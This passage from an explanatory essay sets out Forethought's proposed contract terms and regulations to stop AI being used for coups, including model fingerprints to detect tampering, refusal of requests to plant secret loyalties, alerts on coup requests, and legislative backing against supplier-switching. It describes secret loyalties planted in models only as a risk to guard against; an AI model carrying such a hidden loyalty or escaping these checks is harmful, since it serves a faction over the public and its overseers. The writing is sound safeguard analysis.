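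A contract could include more than a veto. Forethought's proposals for rules and safeguards include:

- AI systems that refuse to help anyone break the law, get around a firm's security or plant a secret loyalty;
- no government use for a party's or a leader's own ends;
- military AI from more than one supplier, with no single person in command of enough of it for a coup;
- systems that alert independent people if somebody asks for help with a coup;
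- a digital fingerprint of each finished model, stored in several places, so that anyone can check whether it has changed.

The fingerprint is probably the cheapest of these. Anyone with access to the model can compare its fingerprint with the stored record, and a mismatch proves that somebody has altered the model. It cannot detect tampering before the fingerprint was taken, so it works best alongside an audit of the training.

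The weakness of contracts is that the buyer can go elsewhere. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and the Pentagon punished it and still had other suppliers. Suppose an army had five possible suppliers, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing a dangerous term. All five would refuse only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Otherwise the army would find a willing supplier, and the firms that refused would lose the business. A legislature could prevent this by requiring minimum terms in every government contract for AI, so that officials couldn't avoid them by switching suppliers. Forethought wants procurement rules, regulation and legislation to back up its safeguards.

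Contracts also bind only the people who sign them, and those people can change them. A president and a founder acting together could quickly remove a veto, and if the contract were secret, nobody else would know. One remedy is to require the signers to file each change with legislators from both political parties before it takes effect. Another is to let someone who didn't sign, such as a court or an inspector, enforce the protections.

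The terms of use in a government contract don't bind a founder who misuses his own models without selling them to the government. Forethought suggests that regulators could require approval before certain dangerous projects begin, inside the firm as well as outside it. That would cover a secret training run, which a release veto misses, but it would also give officials a say over research. Their refusals would be hard to contest because nobody would know what the project would have produced. Applying the requirement only to the largest training runs would leave ordinary research alone, and those runs are hard to hide from the cloud provider that hosts them.
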